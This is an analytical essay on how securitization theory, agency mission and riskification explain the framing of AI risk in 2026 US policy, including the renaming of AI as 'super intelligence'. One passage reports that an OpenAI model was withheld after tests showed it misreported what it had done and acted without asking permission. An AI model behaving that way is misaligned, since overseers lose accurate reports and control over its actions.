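# Securitization theory and agency mission as explanations of how AI risks are framed

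## Securitization, agency mission and the questions they raise about AI

Securitization theory, which comes from international relations, explains how an issue becomes a matter of security. Theories of bureaucratic politics address the narrower question of why government agencies see different things in the same problem. Both apply to artificial intelligence because a single finding about it can often be interpreted in several ways. Suppose testers discover that a frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) can find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help. The developer can treat this as a product defect and add safeguards while standards bodies and consumer regulators monitor the work. A labour ministry could treat the same result as information about the jobs of programmers and security analysts. The government can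 also treat it as a threat to the state, in which case intelligence officers take an interest and the test results may become secret.

Events in 2026 resembled this example. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and within weeks officials who had rarely dealt with AI were central to AI policy. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, attributes the present line-up of officials to the field in which the leap occurred. Frontier models changed cybersecurity, so offices with a stake in cybersecurity took the lead. A comparable leap in biology would probably have given the lead to the offices that handle biological incidents. This fits both the idea that the way a government classifies a finding decides who deals with it and the simpler idea that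 the nature of the danger decides. Telling the two apart is the main difficulty in applying either theory to AI.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, after which the Copenhagen School is named. The end of the Cold War had divided security scholars between those who wanted to keep the field focused on armies and states and those who wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment to the list of threats.

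Wæver had already objected to the second programme in a 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. Wæver argued that the word "security" carries a history of war and national defence, so anyone who calls pollution a security problem also gives the state the leading part in dealing with it, which may not improve matters. Wæver asked what people do when they use the word, rather than which threats count as security problems. Saying "security" is an act in itself, as saying "I promise" is. A representative of the state who applies the word to a development claims a special right to use whatever means will block it.

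The 1998 book divided this act into parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out with references to the original pages. A *securitizing actor*, usually someone whose position gives their words weight, declares that something valuable faces destruction. This *referent object* is often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry or the climate. The *audience*, which may be the public or a circle of political or military leaders, has to accept both the threat and the need for *exceptional measures*, meaning actions outside the normal rules of politics, such as emergency powers or secrecy. Without that acceptance, the declaration remains only a *securitizing move*. *Securitization*, which is unrelated to the financial practice of the same name, is the process by which the issue comes to be treated as a matter of security.

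An issue can be addressed without being securitized. Most public issues go through ordinary debate, trade-offs and legislation, which the theory calls *politicization*. Moving an issue from security treatment back to ordinary politics is called *desecuritization*, which Wæver generally preferred.

E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a beginner's textbook, uses France's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 as an example. President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists that had attacked it for being a country of liberty. Hollande was the securitizing actor, and France and its way of life were the referent object. In the same speech he announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces contested powers at home. The chapter counts this as a successful securitization, but its evidence that the audience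 consented is thin, because it infers acceptance from the fact that the measures went ahead. Acceptance is hard to observe directly, and anyone who applies the theory to AI will be tempted to make the same inference.

A recent American case shows what a securitizing move can look like before anyone has accepted it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in the first days of December 2026. Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, the hypothetical kind of AI that would surpass human abilities. He used the language of emergency, and his audience is clear. But asking Congress to act is ordinary politics, so it is debatable whether his appeal even counts as a securitizing move.

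Presidential language can be much milder. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, opens by praising American innovation, then says that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The passage labels advanced AI a security issue without suggesting that the nation might not survive.

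### Constructed framing, real danger

Calling a security issue "constructed" does not mean that it is imaginary. The textbook chapter explains that theorists who study the securitization of the Islamic State group accept that the group exists and that it organized attacks in Europe. They want to know how those attacks came to count as acts of war. Critical Legal Thinking makes the common comparison with road traffic, which kills far more people each year than terrorists do. Road deaths are just as real, but societies accept them as a given, whereas terrorism has served to justify large surveillance programmes and wars.

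E-IR's *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* quotes the theorists Thierry Balzacq and Stefano Guzzini, who write that the handling of issues as security problems "does not necessarily depend upon objective, or purely material conditions". The word "necessarily" leaves room for cases in which material conditions matter a great deal. A grave danger can be securitized or ignored, and a slight one can be inflated, so we can tell which has happened only by examining the danger itself.

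Writers in this tradition do not always keep the two questions apart. The textbook chapter describes counterterrorism as threat magnification, on the ground that groups such as the IRA killed more people in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s than Islamic terrorists have since. That may be right, but it is a claim about the size of a danger and rests on casualty counts. An analysis of Hollande's speech could not establish it. Some critics of the Copenhagen School, by contrast, want governments to securitize climate change because they think ordinary politics has responded too weakly to the danger.

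Both inquiries apply to AI. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a computer system. People decide whether the result is a matter for the software industry or for the intelligence services, and they can decide this well or badly whatever the test has shown.

### What an agency takes its job to be

Securitization theory is mostly about declarations, but much of government proceeds without them, and there the idea of *agency mission* is more useful. An agency's mission is its staff's widely shared view of their central task, which can differ from the agency's legal mandate. People who share such a view tend to notice the problems that fall within it and to describe new problems in its terms. Several theories of agency behaviour offer explanations for this tendency. The idea predicts that, in the software finding above, a measurement agency would see a need for better tests, a signals-intelligence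 agency an opening for foreign hackers, and a finance ministry a danger to banks.

The US Treasury's conduct in 2026 partly matches the prediction. Its historic security task is to protect the financial sector, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. But Horizon also reports that Bessent pressed for faster action on critical infrastructure in general, well beyond the department's traditional scope. An agency's mission may explain which risks it takes up first but not how far it extends its work beyond them.

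Securitization theory and agency mission can be used together. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, argues that securitization theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what different systems of government do with it afterwards. The study therefore adds "institutional logics", the settled ways in which an administration turns a problem into practice. These are broader than a single agency's mission, but both help explain what happens after an issue reaches the agenda. Later work on securitization also overlaps somewhat with the idea of agency mission, because it examines how police forces, intelligence services and border guards compete over whose knowledge of a threat is right.

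### The offices that recur

The US Commerce Department's AI-testing centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

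An order by Trump on 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal executive (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the new term does not indicate a new subject. CAISI, the middle name, is the most convenient for all three periods. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a centre at NIST with the same initials, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

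CAISI's published list of tasks includes no power to compel developers. It makes voluntary agreements with them and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors and other problems, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome.

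Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models and researches their risks.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It intercepts foreign communications and protects classified and military networks, and its director also heads US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. The NSA's AI work centres on its AI Security Center, which works with CAISI on evaluations. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. It is far smaller than the NSA, with a few dozen staff.

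### Three claims about the security label

Wæver's account of the effects of the word "security" suggests that treating AI as a security issue changes which risks officials see, which actors gain authority, and which measures become acceptable. Evidence could disprove any of these three claims.

Wæver observed that if a state's survival is in doubt, every other question can wait, because a state that no longer exists has no other questions to settle. A security framing should therefore focus attention on dangers that resemble an attack. CAISI's published tasks fit this prediction, since they focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and do not mention lost jobs or discrimination. However, one office's task list is weak evidence, because other offices may cover what it omits.

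In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as some reason to doubt the common complaint that such stories distract from present harms. The review leaves open how they affect the agendas and budgets of institutions, which matters most here. A ministry has to divide its staff and money between risks, while a reader can worry more about one without worrying less about another.

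Wæver argued that those in power can always try to use securitization to gain control of an issue. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), identifies one way they might do this. Security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme, which civilian bodies mostly cannot. But an agency's gain in control supports Wæver's claim only if it comes from the security label, rather than from skills or legal powers the agency already had. The NSA employs some of the government's most skilled cybersecurity experts, and a president might well ask it to examine a model that can hack even if nobody had described AI as a threat to survival.

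Exceptional treatment of AI can mean exempting companies from rules that would otherwise apply, as well as secrecy or new powers for the state. The Copenhagen School's typical examples involve governments taking on extra powers, as France did in 2015. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a nearly irresistible argument against regulating it, and choices that legislatures might have debated become questions of national survival. Lutnick had complained of the opposite abuse that June, saying, as Nextgov reported, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Both complaints could be justified, at different times or about different rules.

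## When AI counts as a security issue

Securitization theorists agree that AI becomes a security issue only when people make it one, but they disagree about what that takes. They start from the philosopher John L. Austin's 1955 lectures on sentences that change a situation instead of describing it. For example, someone who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Austin distinguished the words a speaker says, the act the speaker performs in saying them, such as warning or promising, and the effects on listeners, such as fear or consent.

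Wæver applied this to security in a 1989 working paper. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* quotes Wæver's description of the security claim as "a threat but also a kind of promise". A minister who says that AI threatens the nation frightens people and also pledges that the government will use every means it has against the danger. The statement is still a pledge if the minister is wrong about the danger.

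In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed issues on a spectrum from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. Non-politicized issues are those the state does not deal with and nobody debates in public. Different AI issues fall at different points on this spectrum. Hardly anyone debates the software that routes parcels through a warehouse. Courts and legislatures handle copyright in training data in the ordinary way, while intelligence officials take an interest in models that can break into computers. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether someone has securitized a particular capability or use than to ask about AI as a whole.

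### What helps a claim succeed

According to E-IR's essay on methodology, the 1998 book gives three conditions that help a security claim succeed. First, the speaker follows the grammar of security by describing a mortal threat, a point of no return and a way out. Second, the speaker holds a position of authority. Third, listeners already see the thing in question as threatening, as most people see tanks.

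Warnings about AI usually meet the first condition easily. Authority is harder to establish, because many of the best-known warnings come from researchers and company heads, who know the technology but cannot declare an emergency. An AI model is also just a file on a server and does not look like a weapon, which may be why speakers so often link it to something people already fear, such as a pathogen or a foreign army.

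Even a claim that meets all three conditions can fail to win its audience and remain only a securitizing move. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde count a move as successful once the argument resonates enough to make emergency measures defensible, even if the government never adopts them. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, object that this standard is too vague to use because researchers cannot tell from it how much resonance is enough or how to detect it.

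### Whose acceptance counts

In 1995 Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", but three years later *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which he co-wrote, made securitization conditional on the audience's acceptance. Holger Stritzel concluded that securitization theory has two nearly independent centres of gravity. In one, the speech itself makes something a security issue, so a researcher need only read the speech. In the other, the speaker and the audience negotiate whether it is one, so the researcher has to find out what the audience thought.

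Thierry Balzacq argued for the second version in 2005. In his account, speakers have to fit their claims to the experience and feelings of an audience that can refuse them, and the outcome depends on the circumstances and on the relative power of speaker and audience. Mark Salter then divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations, so a briefing that persuades engineers could fail to persuade television viewers.

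Salter's scheme does not explain how these settings connect. Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert tried to explain this with John Kingdon's model of policy-making, in which recognition of a problem, workable proposals and the political will to act develop separately. Policy changes when all three come together, and a securitizing actor may have to persuade different people about each. Kingdon's model suits AI rather well, because scientists may accept that an AI model is dangerous while officials doubt every proposed remedy and legislators are preoccupied with an election.

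Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 supports the idea of separate audiences. Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers someone to act. When a president makes AI policy by executive order, that audience may be a handful of advisers. The definition still applies, but acceptance becomes easy to obtain and almost impossible to observe from outside.

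Some scholars therefore look at what governments do. Nicole Jackson, who studied trafficking in Central Asia, proposed treating a change of policy as a sign that securitization had taken place. Rita Floyd went further by dropping the requirement that the audience consent. For Floyd, securitization is complete when someone acts on the declared threat and uses it to justify the action. This approach is practical for AI because orders and budgets are much easier to find than evidence of consent. But governments change policy gradually and for mixed reasons. And under Floyd's definition, a government that acts on a danger nobody else believes in has securitized it as fully as one with the whole country's support.

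### Security without speech

Didier Bigo, the best-known member of the Paris School, doubted that speeches matter so much. He studied migration in Europe, where police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts had come to treat migrants as a security problem largely through their daily work, without anyone having to declare an emergency. They shared databases, built risk profiles and met at professional conferences. They also competed for budgets and for the right to define threats, and they tended to find the threats that their tools could handle.

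Baele and Thomson describe two effects of such practices. Officials put security measures in place without any securitizing move, and the public gradually infers from the measures that the issue must be dangerous. A border fence, for example, keeps people out and also leads the public to see them as a threat. If a government moved AI testing into a secure facility and required everyone who worked there to have a clearance, the public might likewise conclude that AI is dangerous, even if no official had said so in a speech.

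Intelligence agencies do many things unrelated to emergencies. If this approach counts everything they handle as securitized, the term means little more than "handled by an intelligence agency". Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had a partial answer. They accepted that security treatment can become an institution, as with secret military programmes, so that officials no longer need to argue for it each time. But they held that in a democracy someone must at some point have argued in public why this kind of matter deserves such treatment. The test is then to look for that earlier argument.

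*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the drivers and consequences of that process, uses a broad definition in which either discourse or practice can securitize an issue. Researchers who count both will find more securitization of AI, and will probably date it earlier, than researchers who require a speech and an audience.

### How far the cybersecurity precedent reaches

Before scholars applied securitization theory to AI, Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer networks in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), with the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia as their main case. They found three features that distinguish cybersecurity from other security subjects.

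*Hypersecuritization* is the use of disaster scenarios in which one failure sets off many others. For example, an attack on a network brings down the banks, the power supply and then the armed forces in quick succession. No disaster on that scale had occurred, so speakers borrowed from the history of war to help listeners imagine one. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarizes a similar warning about AI from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that people could go extinct if they build an intelligence far above their own before they know how to control it. That disaster would also be total and without precedent. But while most listeners could follow the steps from a failed network to a city without power, AI researchers dispute the steps from a capable model to extinction.

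*Everyday security practices* are the familiar experiences that speakers use to make a large-scale scenario believable and to enlist people's help. Anyone who has had a computer virus can picture a bigger one, and can be told to choose a better password. This feature carries over less well to AI, because people who use chatbots at work or school mostly experience errors and convenience, and there is no equivalent of the password that would make them partners in preventing a catastrophe. Everyday experience can still be linked to AI risk in other ways. When a telecommunications failure grounded all flights in the United States on 13 November 2026, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be involved. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Mullin replied that nothing could be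 ruled out. AI already seemed a plausible cause of cancelled flights, though nobody yet knew the actual cause.

*Technification* means treating the issue as one for technical experts, whose judgement then passes for politically neutral. It goes further with AI than with cybersecurity. Victims of a cyberattack can examine their own machines, and independent security firms are paid to do so. The evidence about an unreleased model is usually held by the company that built it, which also hopes to sell it. Outsiders who want to challenge a claim that the model is dangerous or safe may have nothing to examine.

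Expert authority is also less secure in AI. The cybersecurity experts Hansen and Nissenbaum describe could claim to speak for their field. Some of the most prominent figures in AI publicly predict human extinction, while others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, call the technology a universal problem solver. An official who appeals to expert authority therefore has to choose which experts to rely on.

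### Hard cases

The table applies three definitions to cases where their results might differ. The definitions come from the 1998 book, from Floyd, who holds that someone must act on a declared threat, and from the Paris School.

| Case | 1998 book | Floyd | Paris School |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official calls AI an existential threat and nothing follows | A move; a success only if the audience accepts it | No | No |
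| An agency classifies test results without public argument | Only if it rests on an earlier accepted claim | Doubtful, for want of a declared threat | Yes |
| A developer says its own model is too dangerous to release | At most a move | Possibly | Only if security professionals take over |
| The government renames AI "super intelligence" | No | No | Not through the name |

In the first case, "nothing follows" could describe two situations. Perhaps nobody believed the official, or perhaps most people did but the government still did nothing because it was divided, short of money, or had no idea what to do. By the 1998 book's standard, the second situation is a success because emergency measures had become defensible, but Floyd would not count it as one. Senator Sanders's appeal of December 2026 is too recent to classify.

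The definitions differ most sharply over classified test results. Trump's June 2026 order provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. For the Paris School, this is enough to make AI a security issue, because people with clearances now decide who learns what a model can do. The Copenhagen School would look for an earlier public argument and find only a weak one, the order's mild opening remark about national security. Whether secrecy is exceptional also depends on the agency. It is routine at an intelligence agency but would be a real break from practice at a standards institute that normally publishes its measurements.

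Developers supply the third case. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model was not always honest about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems said only that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Headlines variously called these "safety" and "security" concerns, although the stated reasons sound like quality control.

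A company can be a securitizing actor in the 1998 book, which also allows lobbyists and pressure groups to be one, though Wæver's earlier version was written with a representative of the state in mind. The greater obstacle is that a company breaks no rule by declining to sell its own product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* stresses that leading American developers are under no obligation to withhold their most advanced models. Floyd's definition comes closest to counting such a decision as securitization, provided that the company justifies it by a threat rather than a poor test score. The company can, however, start a securitization that others finish. Once a developer has said that its model can break into critical systems, officials have a reason to treat the next one as their responsibility.

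### The order that renamed AI

Trump's renaming order is the strangest of the cases because it is purely an act of speech. In July 2025 Trump complained that he could not stand the word "artificial", and in September 2026 he polled users of his social network on alternatives. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now say "super intelligence". A State Department official instructed diplomats to change their papers. The order followed a week later. Hendrix quotes its text, which commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old term wherever the law permits.

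The order changed very little legally. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that it applies to future official communications and leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants as they were. The alert also notes that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, must propose a new legal definition, and Stanciuc reported that the order gave him 60 days to do so. That definition could matter much more than the name if Congress adopts it, because existing research programmes and standards work depend on the current one.

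The order is a speech act in Austin's sense, since giving something a name was one of his examples of doing things with words. But it does not follow the grammar of security, because it mentions "limitless opportunities" and no mortal danger. Trump came closer to a security claim when he said, of the competition with China, that whoever wins super intelligence wins and that there would probably be no second place. He named a rival and a decisive contest, but losing a contest is different from ceasing to exist. Trump was also arguing for going faster, so it is hard to see which emergency power the remark was supposed to justify.

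The politics of that week suggest another reading, in which the renaming was a countermove. "Superintelligence" had been the word used by people who warn about losing control of AI, and the president took it over as a term of praise. Earlier in the month, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined calls for slower development, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at the White House on the day Trump signed the order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

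That would probably not be desecuritization in Wæver's sense, because legislators would then be arguing about the rules, whereas a voluntary accord leaves many of the decisions with the companies. It is a step towards the non-politicized end of the 1998 spectrum. Meanwhile, security work continued under the new name. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States was testing models and coordinating cybersecurity, and in the same speech he opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. A researcher who follows Bigo and watches the testers would conclude that AI had remained a security matter throughout, even though someone reading only the president's words would think the administration was playing down the danger.

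### Does security language move the public?

If public acceptance matters, experiments should be able to measure it. Researchers could show some people a national-security argument about AI, show others a neutral text, and compare their support for regulation, but they have rarely done so. The closest test is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a longer report.

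All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a senior National Security Council official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third described the same danger but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that risked making the arms race worse. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

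Only one of the six results (three articles and two questions) showed a clear effect. The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article, which carried the same warning, did not have this effect, and the nationalist article did not raise support for such investment. Respondents may have reacted more to Musk than to the warning, or the result may be chance. Answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (-0.05), which suggests that respondents saw less conflict between the two policies than strategists do.

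Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding more security language. It included no questions about regulation, and the respondents answered years before most of them could have used a chatbot. The results therefore do not show that security framing is ineffective.

Later studies test related questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. This counts against the expectation that talk of survival is the most powerful, at least with a popular audience. Officials and legislators may respond differently.

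*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Researchers randomly varied several features of a policy and inferred from respondents' choices which features they valued. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international to national rules. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing but stronger for military AI, the use closest to national defence. The researchers varied the use of AI but not the argument for regulating it, so the results are direct evidence about where people want international rules but only indirect evidence about framing.

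Securitization theory distinguishes between accepting a threat and accepting the measures it is said to justify, while political speeches tend to blur the two. Two American polls illustrate the difference. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's picture of a race for dominance. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. Neither poll was an experiment, and the questions differed, but together they suggest that many Americans accept that there is a race and reject the conclusion that the country must therefore go without rules. Under the Copenhagen definition, the securitizing move is incomplete because these Americans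 have accepted only half of it.

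## Threat, risk and ordinary politics as three ways of framing AI

Much official writing on AI warns of serious harm and asks for new safeguards, but names no enemy and claims no emergency powers. Such texts are hard to classify under a theory that recognizes only security and ordinary politics. Scholars of climate policy had already met this difficulty. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry proposed that speaking about risks, which he called *riskification*, is a different act from speaking about threats.

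Corry distinguishes threats from risks by how the harm comes about. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a town's location on a flood plain. Someone who securitizes an issue wants to defend something valued against an imminent threat. Someone who riskifies it wants to change the conditions that make harm possible, often by making the valued thing sturdier. Defence against an army can end if the army withdraws, but a town on a flood plain has to maintain its dykes indefinitely.

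Corry was responding to writers who held that risk had become the new form of security. In their view, talk of risk lets governments extend exceptional measures to hypothetical dangers and keep those measures permanently. Corry took the worry seriously but argued that riskification is a separate process with its own logic.

In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) compared how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for a changing climate. Unlike Corry, they treated threat-oriented and risk-oriented language as two types of securitization, with ordinary politics as the alternative to both. If a government regulates AI in the language of risk, Corry would say that it has not securitized the technology, while Rhinard and colleagues would say that it has, in a milder way. The terms "threat-based framing" and "risk-based framing"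 leave open whether risk language counts as securitization.

The table shows the three-way scheme as Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells adapted it for AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will directly harm a valued referent object and endanger its survival | Certain conditions could lead to harm to something that people can govern | The issue is one that people can measure, adjust and manage |
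| Political demand | Defend the referent object against an outside threat | Govern better and make the referent object more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading the issue off against other goods |
| Effects | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Justifies precaution, including safety margins | Justifies trade-offs |

### One danger under each framing

Suppose tests show that a model can give people without scientific training useful help in making a biological weapon. An official who presents this as a threat says that a particular terrorist group or hostile state is preparing to use the model and that there is little time to stop it. The official can then ask for measures that would otherwise look excessive, such as classifying the test results, searching users' conversations without the usual warrant, or putting the model under government control.

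The risk-based framing treats the model as one of several conditions that contribute to the risk, and it does not require an attacker. Other conditions include companies that synthesize DNA without checking what their customers have ordered and hospitals that are slow to notice an unusual outbreak. Officials try to improve all of these. Developers test models before release and add safeguards, and DNA companies screen their orders. A regulator might also leave a safety margin by restricting models that are close to the dangerous level of ability but have not been proved to reach it.

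A legislator who treats the matter as ordinary politics asks what drawbacks the safeguards would have. Vaccine researchers may find the same model useful, and a filter that blocks a terrorist's question will sometimes block theirs. Small laboratories may struggle to pay for screening. The legislature debates these drawbacks and agrees on a compromise level of restriction, which it can change the following year.

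These framings can lead to the same measures. In an example from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, a state sees AI-assisted biological weapons as a national threat and responds by requiring safeguards on models and tighter screening of DNA orders. A risk manager would have picked the same two measures. Researchers therefore can't infer the framing from the policy alone. They have to find out how officials justified the policy and whether they bypassed normal procedures.

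Risk-based framing is even harder to separate from ordinary politics. Rhinard and colleagues found risk-oriented securitization that still came across as "business as usual". Aviation regulators also demand safety margins, but hardly anyone would call aircraft certification a security policy.

### Counting codes in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, applied the scheme to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. Each text had to come through an established channel, from an author with enough power or expertise to influence public debate. They found the government texts by searching departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They took the press texts from CNN and *The New York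 Times*. They also included texts with nuanced or contradictory views, to avoid selecting only those that supported a particular hypothesis.

This is a reasonable way to compare kinds of security language. It cannot be used to measure how much of the government's writing on AI concerns security, because the sample would exclude a document about, for example, AI in crop insurance.

The authors marked passages with 30 thematic codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew an initial list from theory and added codes after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and how often pairs appeared together, and reread the passages to interpret the counts. They treated explicit talk of threats and urgent calls to action as signs of threat-based framing. Signs of risk-based framing included underlying causes of harm, everyday dangers and familiar kinds of regulation.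 They do not report checking whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way.

"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. Part of that difference arises because "risk" was three times as common as "threat", but "risk" passages were also more likely to concern regulation (roughly 6%, compared with 2% of "threat" passages).

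The same calculation gives weaker support to the other half of the scheme, the idea that writers on military AI prefer the language of threat to the language of risk. "Militarization" accompanied about 3% of "threat" passages and 2% of "risk" passages, which is hardly a difference, but 7% of "adversary" passages. The numbers therefore better support a contrast between texts about regulation and texts about military rivals.

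The paper's main comparison is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised the president and Congress, and the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which set AI policy for the whole federal government. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. "Risk" accounted for another 42.24% of codings in the order.

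Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's structure and mandate shape how it frames AI. Security and defence bodies write about threats, in line with their missions, while executive departments mostly write about risks to be managed. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither framing and read as ordinary politics. The scientists' texts mostly concerned a separate subject, dangers to humanity as a whole.

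*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, another discourse study, also used securitization theory but reached different categories. It sorted 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 into three patterns, which present AI as an opportunity, as a risk and as an object of control. Its risks are things like algorithmic bias, lost jobs and disinformation, and none of the patterns centres on an enemy. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different texts for different purposes. A researcher who looks for military rivals in security documents will find more of them than one who reads widely about AI and society.

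### Mandate, subject or president

The comparison between the commission and the White House has a serious weakness because the two documents cover different subjects. Congress set up the commission in a defence authorization act. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) quotes its instructions to study how AI could address "the national security and defense needs of the United States". Biden's order covers fraud, discrimination, jobs, competition, consumer protection and privacy as well as security. A report about AI and national defence will mention the armed forces often, and an order to dozens of civilian agencies will mention rules often, so the percentages would differ in this direction even if mandates had no effect on how people see a problem.

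The Congressional Research Service, which produced a third document in the sample, prepares background reports for members of Congress and has no defence mission. Yet "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings in its 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, four times the commission's share, and "adversary" made up 6.21%, slightly more than the commission's 5.5%. If mission explained the language, the commission should have scored higher. The report's subject, national security, explains the result better.

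The paper's example of ordinary politics suggests the same thing. It is a State Department statement from September 2024 that mentions no enemy and no immediate danger. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was speaking at an event on sustainable development, and the department might well have sounded different at a meeting on arms control.

The commission is also a doubtful example of an institution with a mission. Its members described themselves as technology entrepreneurs, university leaders and national security professionals. They came together for a fixed task and would disband when it was finished. They had an assigned subject but lacked the long-established view of a central task that theories of agency mission describe.

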